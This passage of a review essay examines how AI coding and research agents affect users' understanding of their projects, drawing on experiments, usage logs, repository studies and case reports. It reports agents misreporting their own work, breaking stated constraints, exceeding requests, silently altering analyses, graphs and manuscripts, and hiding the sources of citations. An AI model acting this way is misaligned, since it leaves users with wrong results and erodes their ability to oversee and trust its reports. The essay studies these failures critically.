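| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

About half of the overall gap comes from the questions with two equivalent snippets, on which agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A person who typed a line will probably recognise it, so these questions mostly test memory of the code. The questions about what a piece of code is for are better evidence that agent users understood less.

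The last row, which may be the most relevant to design decisions, shows practically no difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation is weak, because both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

The second suggestion fits the scores better, but with only three such questions per student, the experiment could have missed a 10-point difference.

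By the standard Tavantzis and colleagues proposed, failing to recognise one's own snippet may do little harm if the work doesn't require recognising it. The students' instructions set all the rules of the game, so they had few design decisions to lose track of. Agent users also had more code to remember, an average of 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83.

Unlike the people who misremembered where ideas came from, the agent users seemed aware of the gaps in their understanding. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups these ratings tended to match the scores. They still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this was "detrimental in the long run".

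### Extending the code

Agent users did slightly better when they had to extend their games without the agent, but Balepur and colleagues found no clear difference overall. The advantage was 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −16 to +24, so the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

Their statistical model divides this result into three parts. Starting with a better game raised agent users' scores by 17.7 points, weaker comprehension lowered them by 20.4, and everything else added 6.5. Without the better start, which the model removes by controlling for initial accuracy, agent users' advantage reverses, and they would have scored about 14 points lower than chatbot users (6.5 − 20.4).

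The reversed result is less secure than the overall one. The overall comparison is fair because students were randomly assigned to the agent or the chatbot. Controlling for initial accuracy, however, roughly means comparing students whose first versions were equally good. Agent users produced good first versions whatever their skill, but among chatbot users, the more skilled students produced better ones. A chatbot user with a good first version was therefore probably a stronger programmer than an agent user with an equally good one, and might have done better on the extension anyway. The statistical model adjusts for scores on a 12-question web programming quiz, but such a short quiz can't capture all the differences in skill.

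For one small job, the overall result is more useful, and it gives no reason to avoid the agent. A longer project might turn out differently, because the better start comes only once, while gaps in understanding could grow with every change. The experiment had only one round of extension, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Review habits and comprehension

The agent showed its edits as diffs, and students could handle them in several ways. Balepur and colleagues compared the comprehension scores of the students who used each one:

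| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Comprehension | Web programming quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Reject the edits or change them by hand | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Accept all files at once | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accept file by file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Auto-accept here means that sending another request accepted any edits still waiting for the student's approval, not that the student had turned on a setting.

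The gap between 0.615 and 0.777 is only tentative evidence for careful review. Balepur and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It compares six students with seven, and the groups overlap because many students used more than one method. Auto-accepts made up only 5.3% of all the students' review actions. If the six students who auto-accepted were about as active as the others, they handled roughly three quarters of their edits in some other way.

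Skill also explains part of the gap. The students who accepted edits file by file had scored 0.11 higher on the quiz before the task. In a regression that includes both quiz scores and review habits, a difference of that size is associated with a comprehension score about 0.06 higher, roughly a third of the 0.16 gap. The rest could come from more careful reviewing, skills the quiz didn't measure, or chance.

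Comprehension might also affect how people review, since a student who is already lost may move on without looking at each file. Researchers would have to randomly assign students to review methods to find out whether reviewing file by file helps. Even the students who reviewed file by file scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 0.84.

### Learning a programming library

A person also needs general knowledge to understand an agent's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people still acquire this knowledge when AI helps them. The participants were 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with the library, and half of them had access to a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the full solutions.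 Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test. The paper gives this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The effect was fairly large (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

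The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But everyone who used AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the chatbot. The four people who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%.

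These groups are too small to support firm advice, and people chose their own way of working. The evidence on asking for explanations also conflicts. In the game experiment, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code averaged 0.635 on comprehension, slightly below the 0.654 of those who pasted in the task's requirements. Perhaps some of them asked because they were already confused.

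In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected to readers treating the paper as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The results don't support "slower", but they do show that people learned less about Trio with AI in one short session. The participants had little reason to study the library, though, because they were told to finish as fast as they could and were paid a flat fee.

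The quiz covered Trio in general, not the participants' own programs, so a developer could do badly on it and still know what their code does. The experiment therefore tested the knowledge people need to understand AI-assisted work, and it is only indirect evidence of whether they understand a particular project.

### Quoting one's own essay

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) tested a more literal kind of memory in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Their 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions over four months. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no outside help. The Decoder reports that most participants were college students, that the model was GPT-4o and that each essay had a 20-minute limit.

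In interviews minutes after writing, the ChatGPT users were worse at quoting from their essays. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Eleventh Hour Enthusiast's blog summary of the paper, says that 83% of them couldn't produce a single correct quotation, which would be 15 of the 18.

The study drew wide attention for its brain recordings, which showed weaker connectivity in the ChatGPT group. The recordings are weak evidence of whether people knew what claims their essays contained. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can also be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload.

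In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also found that the original paper gives opposite results for the same comparison of quoting accuracy in two places, and they doubted that reciting a sentence is a good test of learning. The original researchers had asked participants about their arguments, which would have been more relevant, but did not report the answers.

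Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no help. This counts against the idea that any outside help weakens memory. A simpler explanation is that people better remember sentences they wrote themselves. Someone who pasted in a paragraph may not be able to quote it but still know its main claim, just as the researcher could forget the wording of her methods section but remember her definition of dropout.

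The ChatGPT users also reported little ownership of their essays. Stanković and colleagues suggest that this may just reflect how much of the text the users had written themselves. If so, the users still knew minutes later that the chatbot had done much of the work. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment had longer to forget, about six days.

### Professionals and unaided performance

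Few of these tests involved working professionals. Shen and Tamkin describe related research by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without technical training did data science tasks with AI. The consultants could do more with the AI, but the improvement didn't last once they lost access to it. This shows they gained no lasting skill, which is different from losing skills they already had.

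*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that in controlled learning experiments, AI often improves people's immediate performance, but their later unaided ability stays the same or falls, depending on how they interact with the AI system. It also cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last part, and people asked more often when help cost them less. But the people who asked may also have been the ones who were struggling. Scores from the first part help to check this, though people with the same score can still differ in how quickly they learn.

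## Evidence from conversation logs and code repositories

In most of the experiments on noticing, memory and understanding, researchers chose the task, and many of the experiments lasted only an hour or two. Conversation logs and code repositories record people's own projects, sometimes over many months. They show what people asked for, what the AI system did and how the files changed, but rarely what anyone noticed. They are therefore better evidence of how design decisions enter a project than of whether anyone kept track of them.

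### How CoTrace assigns requirements

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, introduced CoTrace, a method that uses language models to work out who contributed each requirement in a conversation. It has four stages:

1. A model identifies each outcome that the participants want, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan. It also breaks every message into small actions and labels them by role. A "shaper" action proposes a goal, idea or requirement, and an "executor" action carries out work.
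2. For each outcome, the model lists the requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and links each one to the action that created it. It also records later revisions and deletions.
3. A program picks out actions whose content resembles a requirement, and a model judges whether each of these actions has a direct connection to the requirement, an implicit one or none.
4. The program turns these judgements into scores and adds them up.

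The score of participant p in role ρ for requirement r is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers all of p's actions a in that role, and I(a → r) is the influence of one action on the requirement.

Suppose the researcher in the dropout example asks a chatbot for monthly tables. The chatbot asks whether someone has to be absent for the whole month, and she replies that a dropout is anyone with no login in that calendar month. She stated the requirement, but the chatbot's question prompted it. If her direct connection to the requirement scored 1 and the chatbot's implicit one scored 0.5 (invented values), she would get two thirds of the credit for shaping it and the chatbot would get one third. If credit went only to whoever typed the requirement, she would get all of it.

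When Kim and colleagues checked samples by hand, the goals, requirements and influence labels the model produced were more than 90% accurate. The formula doesn't weight requirements by importance, though, so the colour of a chart counts as much as the definition of dropout.

### Who shaped the goals in 638 conversations

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Depending on the type of task, the models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution.

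The models rarely proposed the overall objective. They proposed sub-tasks more often, and their share was largest for individual requirements, of which they created about 38% in planning conversations and 47% in data analysis. In data analysis they became more active as the conversation went on and eventually added more requirements than the users did. In technical work, they often specified technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness, which users seldom mentioned. The researcher could therefore truthfully say that the study was her idea even if a chatbot had supplied about half of its requirements.

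The assistant often influenced users' requirements too. Kim and colleagues sorted a small sample by hand, and in 60% of the cases where this influence was indirect, the user had seen a draft or other output from the assistant and realised what else they wanted. Design normally works this way, but a requirement in the user's own words isn't necessarily one they would have thought of alone.

Kim and colleagues ran simulations to test what increases the share of requirements that the assistant creates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant. The assistant created 31% of the requirements when the user made ordinary requests, 51% when the user asked open-ended questions (such as whether the assistant could look into a topic), and 70% when the user could give vague directions.

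The assistant's share can rise without the assistant making more choices. If a user states 70 requirements and the assistant states 30, the assistant's share is 30%. If the user states only 13 and the assistant still states 30, its share is about 70%. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues ran the simulation in two settings, and vagueness raised the share by 32 points in one and 18 in the other. The overall rise of 39 points is larger than both, so it can't be a simple average of the two. A model playing a vague user may also be vaguer than a person would be, or accept more of what the assistant produces.

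### Choices that the conversation never mentions

CoTrace counts explicit requirements, so it can miss a choice that an agent makes without describing it. If the agent switches the dropout definition from logins to any activity and reports only that it has "added the phone users", the log contains an action that carried out her request but may contain no new requirement.

Kim and colleagues also analysed logs of people working with agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could act without sending a message first. These agents created 5.6% of the requirements in data analysis, compared with 47% for the chatbots. Kim and colleagues concluded that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But an agent that made as many choices as a chatbot but mentioned fewer of them would get the same low score.

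The two simulated settings were identical except that in one, the assistant had to send a message before every tool use. This rule raised the assistant's share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. Without it, 70.8% of the assistant's messages reported work it had already done. The rule also made the conversations longer (17.0 turns, up from 13.7), so it probably changed how the two sides worked together as well as how much the assistant wrote down. The simulations can't separate these effects, because nobody counted the choices in the finished work.

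Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which counts decisions differently, found a much larger role for agents. It used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

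The two studies used different models and tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Their division into planning and execution also doesn't match the division between design decisions and details. For example, the calendar-month rule could be classified as an approach or as a piece of code, and that choice would determine whether the decision appeared to be the user's or the agent's. A more direct method would be to take each definition or rule in the finished code and search the log for where someone stated it. Any that no one stated there would be a candidate for an implicit decision.

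Even when the assistant states a requirement, the user may not get to consider it before the assistant implements it. In the simulations, the assistant fully implemented 35.3% of its own requirements in the same turn it introduced them, so the user could object to those only afterwards.

### What people thought after seeing the analysis

Kim and colleagues built a viewer for CoTrace's results and tested whether it changes how people see their own contributions. Ten frequent AI users planned one trip with a language model and another with a human partner. They rated everyone's contributions to the AI-assisted session on a scale from 1 to 5, both before and after looking at the session in the viewer.

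| What participants rated | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Their own part in carrying out the work | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| The model's part in carrying out the work | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their own part in setting the goals | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| The model's part in setting the goals | −0.4 | 1.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, the analysis shifted perceived contributions by nearly 2 points, but that figure is for carrying out the work. Participants' estimates of how many of their goals the model had set did not rise on average and, if anything, fell slightly.

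Individual ratings changed more than the small averages suggest, in both directions. If all ten people answered, an average change of +0.2 and an average absolute change of 1.0 mean that increases totaled 6 points and decreases 4. Some people may have given themselves too much credit for the goals and others too little. The viewer also displays numerical scores, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings toward those scores. A comparison group that reread the plain conversation would have helped separate the viewer's effect from that of rereading.

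The participants' comments relate more directly to implicit decisions. Nine of the ten said the viewer helped them notice something new about the session. One was surprised by how much the model had decided without being told. Another agreed with the final outputs but had lost track of who decided the details, saying, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

People who can see who contributed what may still disagree about how to respond. Kim and colleagues also asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and judge two students' logs from a course assignment. With the viewer, they revised three of their four estimates of how much each student had relied on AI. They identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student a grade of 0 and the other left the same student's grade at 100.

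### When developers objected

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which developers corrected a coding agent or pushed back. They collected 20,574 publicly shared sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 extracted the cases from each session, and a second pass discarded nearly half because the conversation did not support them. This left 16,118 breakdowns. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

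| Form of breakdown | Share of breakdowns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.3% | The developer asks for a minimal database change, and the agent builds a full migration workflow |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | The agent takes "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling, but the developer wants separate pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | The agent claims that a deployment succeeded, and the next turn reveals that it didn't |
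| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | The code breaks a feature that used to work |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | The agent blames the cache for a problem in one file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | The developer asks a question, and the agent edits the code |
| Making an operational error | 2.9% | The agent uses the wrong path in a command |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one breakdown can take several forms.

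A broken constraint differs from an implicit decision because the developer had already made the decision and stated it. Misread requests are closer to implicit decisions, because in 44% of them the developer had left an important gap and the agent filled it with something plausible. In a further 4.3% of all breakdowns, the agent lost earlier context and undid a decision the developer had made, for example by going back to a previous interface style.

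From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns became less common per developer message, but broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. These two problems could still have become less frequent. For example, if breakdowns fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while the share involving broken constraints rose from 35% to 45%, broken constraints would have fallen from 35 to 27 per thousand messages.

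The upward trend in misreported work is also weaker than the one in broken constraints. Misreporting makes up 26.7% of breakdowns on the command line and 20.4% in code editors, and the later data contains more command-line sessions, which could account for some of the overall rise. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share of broken constraints rose significantly in both. Misreporting also seemed to rise in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

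Misreported work can make other problems harder to notice. In more than a quarter of the misreporting cases in this study, the agent also broke a constraint and reported that it had met it. A developer who believes such a report has less reason to check, and the study includes only cases where the developer found out.

Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. If a developer doesn't notice that the agent has changed the definition of dropout, notices but lets it pass, or fixes the code herself without comment, her session can look free of breakdowns. This rule partly explains some of the main results. Of the 1,504 breakdowns that visibly ended in a fix, 91.5% required the developer to push back, but breakdowns were counted only if the developer objected. Similarly, the only harm in 90.5% of breakdowns was wasted effort and lost trust,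 with no damage to the system. But a wrong definition that is discovered when her paper goes to review would have caused no visible damage on the day of the session.

The falling rate of breakdowns is ambiguous for the same reason. Agents improved during this period, which probably explains part of the decline, but developers who read less would also object less. The measured rate also depends heavily on what counts as an objection. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Baumann and colleagues, who supplied more than a quarter of the sessions, found that users pushed back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues found only 5 breakdowns per 100 developer messages on the command line and 13 in code editors, but they used a stricter standard of evidence, and a single breakdown can involve several rounds of pushback.

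### How experienced users supervise agents

Claude Code usage logs give some indication of how closely people watch the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

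Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users start by checking each action beforehand and, with experience, let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. This is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone paying more attention. Someone who has turned approval off has to interrupt the agent to stop it, instead of refusing its next action. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, so more can go wrong in each turn. And people who were unhappy with the tool may have left before they became experienced.

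The increase in interruptions among experienced users is also small enough to be read less favourably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* said of the same data that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The figures can't show whether these users read the diffs afterwards, or whether they interrupted over a design decision or a mistyped command.

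Approving actions and reviewing code are separate habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A high rate of automatic approval is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what is in their code. The game experiment by Balepur and colleagues found only a tentative link between auto-accepting edits and lower comprehension.

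According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading. But most of the commands are probably routine, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and it shows them choices before the agent has acted on them.

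Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default let agents act without asking for approval in new sessions on individual and team plans. An automatic check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, but it is not meant to catch changes to design decisions, such as the definition of dropout. The new default also makes later usage data harder to interpret, because researchers can no longer infer from a session without approvals that the user chose to turn them off.

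### Code quality after projects adopt agents

Two studies used code repositories to compare how the code changed in projects that adopted coding agents and in similar projects that did not. Their results seem to conflict. Both use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in the adopting projects after adoption with the change in the other projects over the same months, and attributes the difference to the agents. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agents.

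For example, if warnings rose by 56% in adopting projects and by 20% in the others, the estimated effect would be a 30% increase (1.56 ÷ 1.20 = 1.30). The estimate would be wrong if the adopting teams had been about to start a burst of development anyway.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects. The study dated adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in each repository, and most projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. After adoption, automatic warnings about possible problems in the code rose by 30% and the code's total complexity by 41%. The projects added code much faster at first, but this gain disappeared after two months.

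These are increases in totals, and larger programs usually have more of both. When He and colleagues held program size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. (The paper also gives 25% in its discussion, but its published estimates support 9%.) The size-adjusted figure is the better measure of whether the agent writes more complicated code than people do. The total also matters to a team trying to understand its own project, because somebody may have to read all the code.

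He et al. suggest that the early gain in speed faded because many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor, so the lost speed isn't clear evidence that teams no longer understood their code. Consistent with this, the gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration files. More complex projects did grow more slowly later, but He et al. estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the early gain.

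Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used the same method to examine architecture. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents, mostly Claude Code, with 77 that had not. A program counted architectural smells, which are patterns of dependency that tend to make software harder to change. Examples include two packages that depend on each other and an oversized package that does too many jobs.

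In the six months after adoption, the code grew by 12.8% but the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but this doesn't show that the architecture improved, because the measure falls whenever code grows faster than smells. For example, a project that grows from 100,000 lines with 300 smells to 112,800 lines with 303 smells goes from 3 per thousand lines to about 2.7. Larsen and Moghaddam point this out and warn against relying on density measures when a tool changes the amount of code.

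The lack of a significant change also doesn't show that nothing changed, because the 95% confidence interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. The analysis also left out 24 projects that the program couldn't process, and these tended to be the largest.

Both results can be true because the studies measure different things. Complexity in the Cursor study comes mostly from logic inside functions, while architectural smells come from connections between parts of a program. An agent can keep adding branches to one huge function, as agents did in the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, without creating a new dependency between packages. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. Running both measurements on the same projects would be a fairly simple test.

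The projects also differed in language and age. The Cursor projects were mainly in TypeScript and Python, and half of them had at most three contributors and were less than 18 months old. The Java projects were more than six years old on average. An established structure may leave an agent fewer chances to put code in the wrong place, as one of the two architectures in Sagenschneider's experiment did. If so, the Java result may not apply to a project that an agent helps build from the start.

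Larsen and Moghaddam also argue that the Cursor study found more warnings per line, because warnings rose by 30% and lines by 28.6%. But the 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month, not in the size of the program, so the comparison doesn't show whether warnings per line rose. The analysis that accounts for size found no significant effect on warnings.

Neither study could have detected what went wrong in the dropout project. A script that bypasses the shared definition gives the program one fewer dependency, so a search for bad dependencies would find nothing. The study by He and colleagues also measured duplicated code, but its software usually ignores repetition shorter than ten statements, and a rule for who counts as a dropout can fit on one line. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture what a program's designers intended. Researchers would need a record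 of a design decision to tell whether the code in a repository violates it, and most repositories don't contain one.

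## Case reports, interviews and surveys

The people who worked on a project can often say what they meant it to do, even if nobody wrote it down. Their case reports, diaries and survey answers can therefore connect a change in a file to an earlier decision. But people can only report changes they noticed, so the cases here leave out those that went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many there were. People also tend to work out the causes when they already know that something went wrong.

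### Software projects

In her first post on cognitive debt, Storey described a student team in an entrepreneurship course where teams built software products over a semester and hurried to meet milestones. By week 7 or 8, the team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code and poor architecture. When Storey questioned them further, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

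Storey's post is about AI, but she doesn't say whether the team used AI tools. Student teams lost their shared understanding before such tools existed, because their members are inexperienced and work to short deadlines. She also doesn't say how the other teams on the course worked, so we can't compare this team with them. Her diagnosis may well be right, but messy code and missing explanations often occur together, and each can cause the other.

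The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that on some of his more ambitious projects, he had an AI system write entire features without reviewing how it had implemented them. This worked surprisingly well, he wrote, but he found himself "getting lost in my own projects". He no longer had a firm idea of what the programs could do or how they worked. Each new feature became harder to reason about, and eventually he couldn't decide with confidence what to do next.

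Willison names no project, model or particular decision. He had chosen not to read the code, so his account is weak evidence of whether he would have noticed a change if he had read it. It does suggest that a very experienced programmer can end up unable to explain his own program. Storey later wrote that several people in online discussions had described the same experience, but people who have had it are probably more likely to join those discussions.

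Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context Before Code*, report a case from March 2026 in which a team did keep track of its decision. The small team used an unnamed language model to build a platform where organisations upload documents and question an AI assistant about them. Before anyone wrote code, the developers and stakeholders wrote down that each project's data must stay separate. The model's early versions of the server code still queried the database without filtering by project, so users of one project could have seen another project's documents.

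This kind of mistake is easy to miss in ordinary use. If a test database contains only one project, requests for "all documents" and "all documents in this project" return the same list. The developers added the missing checks by hand. They also created several test organisations and tried to reach one project's data from another, both through the website and by sending requests directly to the server. The model had broken a second written requirement, that the assistant's memory update in the background, by writing code that made users wait for the update.

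Shuvo and colleagues report a risk of exposure, not an actual leak. They don't make clear whether the prompts for the faulty code mentioned the separation rule. They say that developers gave the model architectural constraints, but also that such rules were usually missing from the code unless a prompt stated them. If the prompts included the rule, the model broke a stated constraint; if they did not, it filled a gap with an implicit decision. Either way, the developers could recognise the problem because they had written the requirement down and kept checking the code against it.

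### Definitions that changed during a study

Few people have published cases in which an AI assistant changed a definition, an exclusion rule or an analysis plan during a study. The most detailed account is *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science* (Straus and Hall, 2026). On 3 January 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, released a paper that Claude Code had produced with very little oversight. It extended a 2020 study Hall had co-written on how mailing a ballot to every voter affects turnout and the Democratic vote share in counties in California, Utah and Washington. Within a week Graham Straus, a doctoral student, had rebuilt the new data by hand and rerun the analysis.

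Straus found that the agent had reproduced the original results exactly, but had made several choices of its own in the extension:

- It measured turnout by the votes cast for president, which was not the original study's definition.
- The instructions asked for a comparison of the effects before and after 2018. The agent compared groups of counties that had adopted the reform at different times instead.
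- The instructions suggested a check that left out the 2020 election. The agent left out 2024.
- The paper says that one analysis covers only the California counties that eventually adopted the reform, but the code takes care to include counties that never did.

The new definition of turnout left some data out of the analysis. Claude Code added 252 observations to the original 1,240, equal to two presidential elections in 126 counties, while Straus added 407. Judging by his list of elections, 97 of the 155 observations that Claude Code lacked were county results from 2022, and Claude Code had already collected the vote totals for those. The other 58 came from California's 2021 recall election, which Straus himself had decided to include.

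The choice with the largest effect on the main result involved a definition that stayed the same. The original study could treat a California county as having universal postal voting once it adopted a law called the Voter's Choice Act. Claude Code kept this rule. But from 2020 California posted a ballot to every voter, whether or not their county had adopted the Act, so the rule no longer measured what it used to. Straus ran the analysis both ways. These are the estimated effects in percentage points, using the study's preferred method of allowing for trends in each county:

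| Outcome | Original study, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, counting from adoption of the Act | Straus, counting from universal postal ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share of the vote | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

These estimates are uncertain by at least a few tenths of a point, so the differences between them are modest. A diff would not have shown the problem, because the line of code that defined postal voting hadn't changed. Only someone who knew the new law and the purpose of the rule could have seen that the rule needed replacing.

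The comparison that the agent skipped might have mattered more to readers. Straus ran it with one of the methods that allow for county trends and found an effect on turnout of 2.3 points up to 2018 and only about 0.1 points afterwards. When Straus did not allow for those trends, the drop was too uncertain to count as a difference.

Straus and Hall still thought the agent had done a remarkably good job on the main extension, and that its small mistakes there were ones a person might make. They were much more critical of the new analyses. They also complained that the agent had kept too few records of its decisions, possibly because the prompt wasn't clear enough about this. Hall had deliberately supervised it very little, so the case shows what an agent may change when nobody is checking, not what a careful supervisor would miss. It is also hard to say exactly whose plan the agent departed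 from, because Hall said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science* that he had first used the Claude chatbot to come up with a plan.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026), in *Vibe physics*, describes a case with much closer supervision. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation over two weeks and more than 110 drafts, without editing any files himself. He asked for a graph with an uncertainty band that combined three specified sources. The model dropped one of the sources as too variable, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz thought the graph looked great until he found out what the model had done, and he concluded that he would have to check every step. He added that he would have had to do the same for a graduate student's first project.

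Other cases take up only a sentence or two in papers about something else:

- *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) discloses that a statistic comparing players' decisions in a game at first included decisions made without ammunition. An AI agent had also silently shortened a draft of the manuscript. Checks that the researchers had fixed in advance caught both problems.
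- In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a Claude agent ran the studies under a researcher's direction. One analysis plan carried a claim that it came before the result, but the agent had computed the result a day earlier. The plan has since been withdrawn.
- *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) reports that Claude Code misidentified some data files and used an artificial dataset without pointing this out. The researcher had to catch it.

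These disclosures come from people who checked and were willing to report what they found, so they can't show how common such changes are. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) suggests one reason other changes may stay hidden. An analyst can ask an AI assistant to try one exclusion after another until a result looks convincing, and by default nothing records the earlier versions. The paper calls this "invisible forking". Its examples seem to be illustrations rather than documented cases, and the claim applies better to casual chats than to coding agents, whose sessions and file history often survive.

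Where a record exists, it can show that changes to the measurements are routine. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose and carried out their own studies while an AI critic commented on them. The critic's comments never changed an agent's choice of question, but in every run they changed how the agent compared or measured something. In one study, for example, the agent switched from judging the smoothness of a set of curves to counting false alarms and missed events. This was probably an improvement, and anyone who reads the record can see the change. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, call for controlled studies of people who delegate research to AI in this way, which would give a better idea of how often they miss such changes.

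### A note system that hid its own contribution

An AI system can also lose track of an idea's source and pass the mistake on to its user. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, describes this problem in Alicia, a personal agent he had built and used since January. Alicia searches his private notes and writes syntheses of several notes at a time. It stores these syntheses with the notes, so later searches can find them too.

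In one answer, Alicia said that courage requires vulnerability because a person must feel the body's fear signal and not suppress it. It cited Ouilhet Olmos's note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, but it hadn't opened that note. It had opened one of its own syntheses, which made the claim and credited the note, but it didn't cite the synthesis. The note contained the book's details and a general remark about feeling and thinking, but nothing about courage. The link led to a real file and the answer sounded reasonable. Ouilhet Olmos found the problem only when he traced the claim back while examining a test of the language model Qwen 3.5 9B.

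A data scientist then reviewed 33 citations from the test. Twenty had come through a synthesis in this way, 12 led to notes that Alicia had opened, and one was unclear. The reviewer also judged whether an excerpt from the cited note supported the claim:

| Support in the cited note | Citations that came through a synthesis | Citations of notes Alicia had opened |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 6 |
| Partial | 7 | 1 |
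| None | 6 | 5 |
| Not checked | 5 | 0 |

Citations that came through a synthesis were much less likely to have full support. But the share with no support was about the same in both groups (6 of the 15 checked and 5 of 12), so hidden syntheses can't be the only reason for bad citations. The sample comes from three prompts and one person's notes, only one reviewer judged it, and the material isn't public.

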